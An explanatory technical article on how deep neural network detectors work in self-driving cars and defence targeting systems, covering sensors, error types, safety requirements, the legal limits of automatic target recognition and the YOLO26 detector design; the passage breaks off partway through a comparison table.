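# Deep neural networks for image recognition in self-driving vehicles and defence targeting: reliability and failure modes

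## What image recognition does in a vehicle and in a weapon

Image recognition is the use of software to find and name objects in pictures and other sensor data. Since about 2012 the leading method has been the deep neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars use these networks to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Armed forces use them to find tanks, launchers and people in drone video and satellite images, a task military engineers call automatic target recognition (ATR). The two fields use similar networks but differ in who or what acts on the output, and therefore in which mistakes do the most harm.

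### A pedestrian in front of a car

When a woman steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a driverless car, the car's camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Nothing in the grid labels the pixels that show her. A neural network takes in the grid, often together with data from other sensors, and outputs a list of objects. The woman's entry might consist of the four corners of a box around her, the word "pedestrian" and the number 0.91.

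Each entry in the network's output combines the results of three tasks. Detection finds that an object of interest is present. Localisation gives its position, usually as a box in the image or in three-dimensional space. Classification assigns it to one of a list of classes, such as pedestrian or tank. The entry also includes a confidence score from 0 to 1. A network that does all of this together is called a detector.

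The software downstream uses only the list, not the picture. A tracker links the woman's box to her box in the previous frame and computes her speed and heading. A predictor extends her path a few seconds ahead. If that path crosses the car's, a planner requests braking and a controller turns the request into brake pressure. If she is missing from the list, the planner does not request braking for her.

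Real self-driving systems combine image recognition with other sensing, prediction and planning. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A second network interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer of software checks that path. Tesla and Wayve describe a single network that runs from sensor data to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate the contrast, since Waymo also trains its modules jointly. Still, an explicit list of objects makes reliability easier to judge, because an engineer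 can compare it with what was actually in the street.

### An armoured vehicle under a drone

When a drone's camera films an armoured vehicle parked along a tree line, the network does the same job at the same stage as in a self-driving vehicle, turning pixels into a box, a class and a score. But its output may then go to a person at a screen.

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for AI-assisted targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes how it works. Neural networks label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and each target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review and validate the labels. In the same interface, a user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft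 or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effect.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds across the whole force. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but does not report error rates or how long an analyst looks at each detection.

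### How a network learns

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer receives the image's pixel values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as setting negative sums to zero) and passes the results on. A "deep" network has many layers. A detector can have millions of weights, which are not set by hand.

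Training sets them. People first draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images and name each one. The network starts with random weights and produces nonsense. A formula called the loss, L, condenses the gap between the network's output and the human labels into one number. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w: how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step against its slope,

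w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times, until the loss stops falling. Engineers then freeze the weights and copy them into every car or drone.

Training on example images shapes a network's weights, which capture statistical regularities, so a drone need not carry the images themselves. If the drone mistakes a van for a tank, an inspector cannot find a line of code that explains why. People often describe this kind of recognition as matching, which is a loose description of a trained network. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman speaks of drones that compare camera images with examples loaded beforehand.

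The same calculation produces the confidence score, which looks like a probability but often isn't one. The trade outlet Unmanned Systems Technology, relaying an account by the defence vendor Sightline Intelligence, warns that scores indicate relative certainty, not the statistical chance of being right. Of a hundred detections with a score of 0.9, well under ninety may be real objects. Engineers choose a threshold and discard every detection that scores below it. Lowering the threshold means fewer real objects are missed but more false detections are accepted.

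The standard measure of a box's quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests accept anything above 0.5. If she is far down the road and both boxes measure only 12 by 30 pixels, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 60 pixels out of 660. The IoU is then 0.09, and she is counted as missed.

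### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light. It gives the finest detail and can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. However, a single camera does not measure distance, and darkness, glare and fog degrade its images. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a person on foot or a running engine stands out at night. Its images are coarser and have no colour.

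Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the object is 60 metres away. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures an object's speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works in darkness, rain and fog, but its resolution is low, and echoes from guardrails and road signs can produce false detections, as Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues note in their survey of vehicle sensors, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

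The survey's text describes lidar as reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog, but its comparison table rates lidar as poor in bad weather. The table is probably more accurate, because water droplets scatter laser light. Waymo (2026) lists better penetration of bad weather among the improvements to its newest lidar, which suggests that weather was a real problem for earlier versions. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, so the lidar and radar still supply data when dirt or rain limits a camera's view.

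Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is used mostly in defence targeting rather than in self-driving vehicles. An aircraft or satellite records radar echoes from many points along its path, and software combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. The resulting image is sharp enough to show vehicles, and radar works through cloud and at night. The image shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, so metal edges appear bright and shadows fall away from the radar instead of the sun. A network trained only on photographs is of little use on SAR images.

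### Who acts on the output

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether a person is also watching. For cars, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
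| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a typical driver could drive |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver, who must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, anyone on board is a passenger, but only within the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic for which the maker designed the system. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment, but it may be the system through which most drivers come to depend on pedestrian detection. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a US rule published in the Federal Register, requires emergency braking for pedestrians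 on all new light vehicles from its compliance date.

Manufacturers assign a driving automation level according to what they intend the system to do, as SAE International stresses, and no test can establish it. The level does not measure quality. A buyer can learn from "Level 4" who is supposed to respond to a pedestrian, but not how often the detector misses one.

In military targeting, Maven's software proposes targets and a person decides. Terminal guidance gives software more control. A person chooses the target, and software follows it through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the final 500 metres. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that in November 2025 another Ukrainian drone struck a Russian tank this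 way after its link had failed.

Some weapons select targets themselves. McAuliffe classes the Russian V2U drone as one of these because Ukrainian analysts found no external communications hardware in recovered variants from late 2025, so no operator could have confirmed a target after launch.

The line between following a target and selecting one is blurred, as in a July 2026 strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. McAuliffe, apparently describing the same attack, calls the drone partially autonomous because operators had picked the general area and software chose only the final strike point.

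Militaries also speak of a human "in the loop", who takes part in the critical decision, and a human "on the loop", who monitors and can intervene. A human on the loop needs a working radio link, but these drones have autonomous functions largely because that link fails.

### Four kinds of error

A detector can make four kinds of error. It can fail to report a real object (a miss), report an object that is absent or is not of the class sought (a false alarm), assign a real object the wrong class, or give its location incorrectly.

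In a car, the obvious danger is a miss. A false alarm is less deadly, but a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. In a weapon, a miss tends to be less dangerous than a false alarm or a wrong class, either of which can send a missile into a civilian car. A miss usually means that a target escapes, though it can be fatal when a gun is protecting troops from incoming drones. Position errors matter most in terminal guidance, where the drone steers by the bounding box. If the box shifts from a tank to the van beside it, the drone steers towards the van.

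Classification errors can also kill on the road. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. The classification then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

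At first detection the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles an hour. Braking at the system's own limit would have stopped it in roughly 28 metres, plus a short distance while the braking force built up. By the time the software recognised an emergency, about 23 metres remained. It then held back braking for one more second, because Uber had built in that delay to avoid false alarms.

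The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the system kept changing its classification of her. This was a major cause of the collision, though not the only one, because later software relied on the classification to predict her movement. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also cites shortcomings in Uber's risk assessment.

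### Why these errors are not random faults

Distribution shift and adversarial inputs both make errors more likely. Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it processes in use, such as snory roads for a car trained in Arizona, or camouflage netting over tanks that the training images showed in the open. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that even a change of lighting or camera can degrade performance. An adversarial input is an object or signal that someone designs to make a network err, such as a painted pattern that prevents detection. Opponents can search for a network's weak points when designing these inputs.

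Engineers protect against random hardware failures by fitting a spare. If a component fails once in 10,000 trips, two independent ones fail together about once in 100 million. This calculation does not apply to copies of a neural network, because they all have the same weights and make the same error on the same input. A second copy fed by the same camera therefore gives no protection against the first one's errors.

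The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the Tempe trip. Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same software, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The same weakness was present in every car on every trip, and it could cause a crash if someone crossed away from a crosswalk as a car approached.

Errors cluster around kinds of scene rather than worn-out parts, though they can look random because no two camera frames are identical and a small change in the pixels can change the output class. This helps engineers, who can replay a recording, reproduce the error and send new weights to the whole fleet. The new weights will have their own errors, which the whole fleet will also share.

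## Deciding what must be recognised, where, and how reliably

Before anyone trains a detector, someone has to specify which objects it must find, in what conditions, at what distance, and how often it may fail. The specification must allow for some failures because no detector is perfect. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. One example is a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Current perception systems cannot meet this requirement every time, and enough testing will always reveal a violation.

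Engineers also cannot specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated vehicles, treats turning a goal such as "detect pedestrians" into a pixel-level specification as an open problem, because postures and visual conditions vary too much. Engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to a numerical requirement for the detector.

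### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) determines much of what its detector has to handle. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a traffic-jam system follows the car ahead on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels. It does not operate in rain or roadworks, and it prompts the driver to take over before an exit. Its detector does not need to recognise cyclists at junctions, but it must still detect a person who has climbed out of a stopped car.

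In their view, narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) usually lowers risk more than any other measure. It can also raise the standard the car has to meet, because the usual aim is to do better than human drivers, who also crash less in easy conditions.

The car must also use perception to judge whether it is inside its operational design domain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. If the software wrongly judges that a road qualifies, the system may engage and prompt the driver to let go where manual steering is still needed.

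### Triggering conditions

Even inside the ODD, the detector fails in some circumstances. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as in the Tempe crash. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system and so leads to a hazard.

Low sun is one triggering condition. When a car drives west in the evening, glare in its camera can cause the detector to miss a man crossing ahead. The underlying weakness is the limited ability of the camera and network to pick out a dark figure against the glare, which the standard calls a performance insufficiency.

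A specification can also omit something the car may encounter. Suppose it lists dogs and deer but not wild boar. Nobody then labels boar in the training images or tests for them, and the detector may report a boar as a dog or not at all. The detector could meet its specification and the car would still hit the boar. This is an insufficiency of specification, for which ISO (2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. Although more images of glare may help with low sun, more images of dogs and deer will not help much with boar, so someone has to add boar as a class or require the car to brake for any large object, whatever its class.

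The list of triggering conditions is never finished. In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) point out that e-scooters were unforeseen when they first appeared on the roads but soon stopped being rare.

A requirement also has to hold under each condition separately. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, set a lidar detector to discard uncertain detections so that wrong ones stayed below a fixed share of those it kept. They tuned the cut-off on nearby cars or in clear weather, then applied it unchanged to distant cars or in rain. When they counted frame by frame, some of the transferred cut-offs broke the limit. But frames from one recording are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to tell whether the limit had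 been broken. They conclude that a result from clear weather cannot be assumed to hold in rain without a test in rain.

### How far ahead the detector must work

Stopping distance sets the minimum range. A car travelling at speed v covers v × t before the brakes act, where t is the delay, and then v²/2a while braking at a constant deceleration a:

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², which is firm but achievable on a dry road, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres under braking. From 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), it travels 15.3 metres during the delay and 77.8 metres under braking, about 93 metres in all. Slightly more than doubling the speed therefore quadruples the stopping distance. The traffic-jam system, limited to 60 km/h, needs about 31 metres.

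The detector must report the pedestrian before the car gets that close. The half-second must cover the whole delay between light reaching the camera and the brakes taking effect, including any extra frames the tracker needs to confirm the detection. Each additional tenth of a second adds 3 metres at 110 km/h. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 110 km/h rises to about 171 metres, so a car whose detector has a range of 100 metres must slow down, or its ODD must exclude such roads.

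Recognising objects at a greater distance also means recognising them from fewer pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has about 32 pixels per degree. A person 1.7 metres tall is then roughly 135 pixels high at 23 metres and about 33 pixels high at 93 metres.

Sensors must also cover the right directions, because a car with excellent forward vision can still be unfit to merge. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Ye and Wang that uses the geometry of a motorway entrance to derive both the range and the angle a car's sensors must cover.

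### How many misses are tolerable

Suppose a developer tolerates one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and a pedestrian is in the car's path once per 100 hours. Both figures are illustrative. In 10 million hours the car has 100,000 such encounters, and only one may end in a collision. If every miss causes a collision, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. In general,

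tolerable miss probability = tolerated collision rate ÷ (encounter rate × probability that a miss causes a collision),

which here is 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻² × 1) = 10⁻⁵.

The answer depends heavily on its inputs:

| Change to the example | Tolerable misses |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Only one miss in ten causes a collision, because the pedestrian jumps clear or another sensor triggers the brakes | 1 in 10,000 |
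| Misses may use up only a tenth of the collision budget, and other failures take the rest | 1 in 1 million |
| A pedestrian is in the path once an hour, as in a busy city centre | 1 in 10 million |

The tolerated collision rate is a choice, usually based on how people drive. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculate from German accident statistics that human drivers on motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. They propose that automated cars be 10 to 100 times safer than people, which they translate into one collision per 1 million to 10 million hours. The example above is at the strict end of that range.

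The encounter rate depends partly on the system itself. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise a similar formula in ISO 21448 for treating such rates as known facts about the world. A car's route planning changes what it meets, and a system that works only in traffic jams will spend far more time behind lorries. They also object that the formula covers one chain of events at a time, although several chains can lead to the same injury and their risks add up.

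In the example, a miss means failing to report the pedestrian in time to stop, over an approach lasting many frames. A detector that misses her in one frame will often miss her in the next, because both show the same woman in the same dark coat and the same light. The most misleading assumption is that errors in successive frames are independent. If a detector missed her in one frame out of ten and the errors were independent, the chance of missing her in five frames running would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and a mediocre detector would appear to meet the target. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores this dependence and counts 500 consecutive missed frames the same as 100 separate lapses of five frames each.

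They estimate that a motorway car spends about 20% of its time in situations where failing to see the vehicle ahead would lead to a collision. (They also print 17.6%, but their table adds up to 19.9%.) To keep severe collisions to one in 10 million hours, the car could then have a dangerous miss only about once in 2 million hours. For an academic lidar detector with a recall of around 90%, their model predicted a severe collision about every 25 minutes. That result assumes that every missed vehicle is standing still, and a commercial car would combine several sensors, so it is a poor guide to the safety of cars on sale. But it shows that a recall that looks respectable in a research paper can be far below what a car needs.

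BMW's method uses the same arithmetic with one more factor, the chance that a collision injures someone. Werling and colleagues consider a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which their example car meets once in 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it always hits the vehicle, and one such crash in ten is fatal. If this scenario is allowed to cause one fatal crash in a billion hours, the system can fail in one encounter out of 2 million. Showing that directly would take about 2 million trials without a failure, so Werling and colleagues divide the task among camera, lidar and radar channels.

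Some hazards lead to no requirement for the detector. The same authors estimate that a tree will fall into the gap in front of their car about six times in a billion hours, and they accept that risk. In another example, they remove a lane-change function because it would need an unrealistically low failure rate.

False alarms need a limit too, or engineers could meet any limit on missed detections by lowering the confidence threshold until the car brakes at shadows. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO's example of emergency braking. They divide the total distance vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between such collisions. The system may brake needlessly at most once in that distance. This limit is cautious because most needless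 braking does not cause a rear-end collision.

A single miss rate for all roads also does not show where misses do the most harm. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure does more harm on open road than at junctions when the car is driving fast, but more harm at junctions when it is driving slowly.

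### A published example: the stop sign

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, traces a requirement down to a neural network. It applies ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) to a detector that finds stop signs in camera images.

The derivation begins with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins gives no value for it. Dividing by the number of signs the car expects to pass gives a permitted probability of missing any one sign. The car's speed, its braking in poor conditions, the camera's frame rate and the number of frames the software needs before it acts then lead to three requirements:

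- The detector must correctly report a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

With gentle braking at 3 m/s² and a half-second delay, a vehicle travelling at about 74 km/h can stop within 80 metres. The 95% figure is harder to interpret. A detector that detected 19 out of 20 stop signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth would meet it on average, but the vehicle would drive through one stop sign in twenty. The most important number for safety is therefore a limit on misses for each sign, which the requirement lacks.

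The false-alarm requirement is ambiguous, but it probably means that the detector must report no sign in at least 99% of frames that don't contain one. At ten frames a second, that would allow one false stop-sign detection every ten seconds on average, so later software would have to wait for several detections in a row before braking.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one target that engineers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. Developers must show that meeting the target satisfies all three requirements, including that an acceptable overlap in the image corresponds to an error below 1.2 metres on the road. The network must also reach this score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and obstruction of up to half of it. If it cannot manage the thickest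 fog, the developers may restrict the car's ODD to thinner fog, so the ODD and the detector's requirements change together during development.

### What makes something a lawful target

An engineer working on self-driving vehicles can define "pedestrian" as a class and count how many pedestrians the network misses. A targeting system needs to recognise lawful targets, but a camera image contains only some of the information that determines whether a target is lawful.

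Armed forces work from target lists, whose entries often name a particular object in a particular place, such as a command post at given coordinates. Planners also keep no-strike lists of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A detector classifies objects by type, such as "tank" or "launcher", so someone must still establish that the force may attack the particular tank detected. Soldiers call this step positive identification, and US forces commonly describe it as reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. They attach no percentage to "reasonable certainty", so engineers cannot derive a tolerable error rate from it as they can from accident statistics.

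This practice is based on the legal rule of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Of those four grounds, only an object's nature comes close to being a category that can be recognised by appearance.

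### Why appearance often does not settle it

If the army leaves a barracks and the local authority turns it into a school, the building may look exactly the same from above. A network that receives the same image gives the same output, but the right answer has changed from "military objective" to "protected". Training on such images cannot make the network right both times. If one in fifty buildings of this design now serves civilians, a detector that identifies the design perfectly will still point to a protected building once in every fifty reports. Information from outside the image would help, such as a recent record of who uses the building or a longer watch that shows children arriving in the morning. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a real example of this problem.

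The same difficulty arises with people. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Some signs are visible, such as raised hands, a white flag or a discarded rifle. But a wounded soldier and a sniper can look just alike when lying still, and a thermal camera may show both as the same warm shape. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the same person, in the same clothes and still classed as "adult", can be a lawful target at noon and protected in the evening.

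The law also requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. A confidence score does not measure that doubt, because a score of 0.98 for "barracks" is based on the building's appearance and does not show who is inside.

### The case for narrow target classes

Some argue that weapon designers can avoid much of this problem by choosing targets carefully. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, rule out their use against people, and limit where and for how long they operate. A battle tank, a warship or an incoming missile has no close civilian counterpart, so its appearance mostly indicates its legal status. Engineers can count and reduce the remaining errors, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. Limits on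 area and time then work much as an operational design domain (ODD) does for a car.

The argument for narrow classes is strongest for incoming missiles, which cannot surrender or change their use. It is weaker for tanks, whose crews can surrender. Even a tank that is a lawful target may stand beside a block of flats. The attacker must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which a detector trained to find tanks does not do. The argument is of little help with the vans, pickup trucks and motorcycles that both soldiers and civilians drive. A force that kept to narrow classes would have to leave decisions about those vehicles to people with more information than the image provides.

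## How a detection network turns sensor data into objects

A requirement can limit how often a detector fails, but the kinds of failure depend partly on the network's design. Some errors follow directly from choices engineers make before training, such as the size of the input image or the list of classes. YOLO26 is a useful example because it belongs to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which YOLO26's developers call the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*).

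### From pixels to features

The software first resizes the camera image, commonly to 640 by 640 pixels. The first part of the network, the backbone, then applies filters to the resized image. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image, so each output value depends only on the few pixels beneath it. One filter may give large values at vertical edges. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The filters' output values are called features.

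The backbone also shrinks its feature maps in stages, which saves computation. YOLO26 predicts from three maps, with 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions, or 8,400 in total. These positions lie 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart in the image, respectively. The coarsest map suits a lorry that fills the frame, and the finest suits distant objects. Connecting layers pass information between the maps, so a position on the finest map also carries some context from its surroundings. Engineers call this arrangement a feature pyramid.

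Shrinking an image can make distant objects too small to detect. A pedestrian 93 metres away is about 33 pixels high in a camera image 1,920 pixels wide. After the image is resized to 640 pixels across, the pedestrian is 11 pixels high and about 3 wide, narrower than the spacing of the finest feature map. Sapkota and Karkee (2026) argue in *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* that a larger network cannot restore detail removed by resizing. They trained three YOLO generations to find young apples and their stems among leaves. The best result came from the second-smallest of five network sizes, trained on 960-pixel images, and larger networks did not consistently do better. But a 960-pixel image has 2.25 times as many pixels to process as a 640-pixel one.

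### Boxes and class scores

At each of the 8,400 positions, the last part of the network outputs one score per class and four distances, from that position to the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. If the distances are 18, 45, 22 and 55 pixels, the box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall.

The way a network encodes these distances can also cause errors. Earlier YOLO versions built each distance from 16 steps, numbered 0 to 15, so on the coarsest map no edge could be more than 15 × 32 = 480 pixels away. That rarely matters in a 640-pixel image, but in a 1,280-pixel image a lorry alongside the car can be too big for any box the network can draw. Jocher and colleagues removed the limit, and average precision (AP), the measure used in the stop-sign example, rose from 61.8 to 64.0 out of 100 for large objects at that resolution.

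For each class, the network computes a raw number z and converts it to a confidence score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A z of 2.3 gives a score of 0.91. Engineers fix the list of classes before training. Ultralytics's ready-made YOLO26 detectors use the 80 classes of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, which include "truck" but not "tank". Given a picture of a tank, such a network may output "truck", or it may give all 80 classes a low score, in which case the confidence threshold removes the tank along with the background. The network has no output for "large object of unknown kind". A car's detector can likewise mislabel or miss a wild boar if the car's specification leaves out that class.

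Classes that overlap in appearance cause a milder version of this problem. In *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, Upganlawar (2026) trained a lidar detector on simulated data and tested it at a real junction. The detector found trucks but regularly reported them as "vehicle", a separate class in that test.

### What the training loss counts

Before it can compute a loss, the training program has to match positions on the maps to labelled objects. YOLO26 looks at the positions inside each labelled box and picks those whose current predictions fit best, up to ten per object. In simplified form, the loss is then

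L = λ₁ · L_class + λ₂ · L_box,

where engineers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The class part adds −log p where an object of that class is present and −log(1 − p) where it is not. A real pedestrian with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The box part grows as the predicted box departs from the true one, for example as 1 − IoU.

If a labelled box is too small to contain a grid position, the network cannot learn from that object. This happens more than half the time for a pedestrian 3 pixels wide on a grid with 8-pixel spacing. Jocher and colleagues corrected this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when selecting positions. Average precision (AP) for small objects rose only from 29.0 to 29.6, so the missing examples were probably a minor reason why small objects are hard to detect.

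Training also lowers the scores wherever there is no label, including over real objects that the annotators skipped. Jocher and colleagues found many such objects in the training images for one version of YOLO26. When they used another network to label these objects, AP rose by 1.1 points. The loss also gives a pedestrian in the car's path no more weight than one behind a fence, unless engineers change the weighting.

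### Removing duplicate boxes

Because several positions learn to report the same object, the raw output contains many nearly identical boxes. Most detectors clean it up with non-maximum suppression (NMS):

1. Discard every box whose score is below the confidence threshold.
2. Keep the highest-scoring box that remains.
3. Delete every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, such as 0.5.
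4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the boxes that are left.

The procedure assumes that two boxes with a large overlap show the same object, which is false in a crowd. Suppose two pedestrians each fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one stands 12 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes share 28 × 100 = 2,800 pixels and together cover 5,200, so the IoU is 0.54. Even if the network detected both people correctly, NMS deletes the box with the lower score. While the two walk together, the car will probably brake for the one that remains. The danger comes when they separate, because the second person then appears with no recorded speed or direction. In a drone's video, the deleted box could show a civilian standing beside a soldier.

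A higher overlap limit keeps more boxes around neighbouring objects, but also more duplicates. In Upganlawar's lidar test, each pedestrian's box was about 0.7 metres across and the limit was 0.3. Perfect boxes would reach that limit only if two people's centres were within about 38 centimetres of each other, but predicted boxes are often off by more than a few centimetres, so they can reach it when people are farther apart. Upganlawar first reported that raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians improved overall accuracy more than fivefold, but a later test that returned to 0.3 lost almost no accuracy. A low limit can remove correct boxes, but it is unclear how much this affected that detector.

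*Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Zhao, Wan and Chan, 2025) describes Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. The paper's own method estimates how crowded each part of the image is and allows boxes to overlap more in the crowded parts. Zhao, Wan and Chan also point out that crowds cause problems during training, because a position where two people overlap could belong to either of them.

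YOLO26 can also run without NMS. It has a second set of output layers trained to give one box per object, up to 300 per image, though using them lowers AP by 0.6 to 0.8. Jocher and colleagues made these layers the default, but Ultralytics has since gone back to NMS because it is slightly more accurate.

### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

In the mid-2010s the most accurate detectors worked in two stages. Faster R-CNN, the best known, first proposed regions that might contain an object, then classified each region and refined its bounding box. If the first stage proposed no region for an object, the second stage could not detect it. One-stage detectors such as YOLO skipped the proposal step and predicted boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass, which made them faster but at first less accurate.

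Transformer detectors, which began with DETR in 2020, predict the objects in an image as a set. The network uses a fixed number of "queries", often 300. Each query is a list of numbers that the network updates with features from across the image, then turns into either one box with class scores or "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of queries and labelled objects that gives the lowest total loss. Any query left over is trained to output "no object", so duplicate boxes raise the loss and NMS becomes unnecessary. However, *CrowdQuery* (2025) notes that transformer detectors struggled in crowded scenes until researchers adapted them.

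Transformers usually cut the image into patches and compare every patch with every other. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,600 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Doubling its width and height gives 6,400 patches and 16 times as many comparisons, which encourages engineers to use low-resolution images, where distant objects are more easily lost. In *GTR*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the comparisons with scans across the image, so that computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Their networks took between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia computer made for cars.

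Feng and colleagues also compared the newest detectors on COCO, where "small" means less than about 32 by 32 pixels. These are the largest versions they tested:

| Detector | Type | AP, all objects | AP, small | AP, large | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-X | One-stage, without NMS | 56.9 | 41.3 | 72.7 | 3.1 ms |
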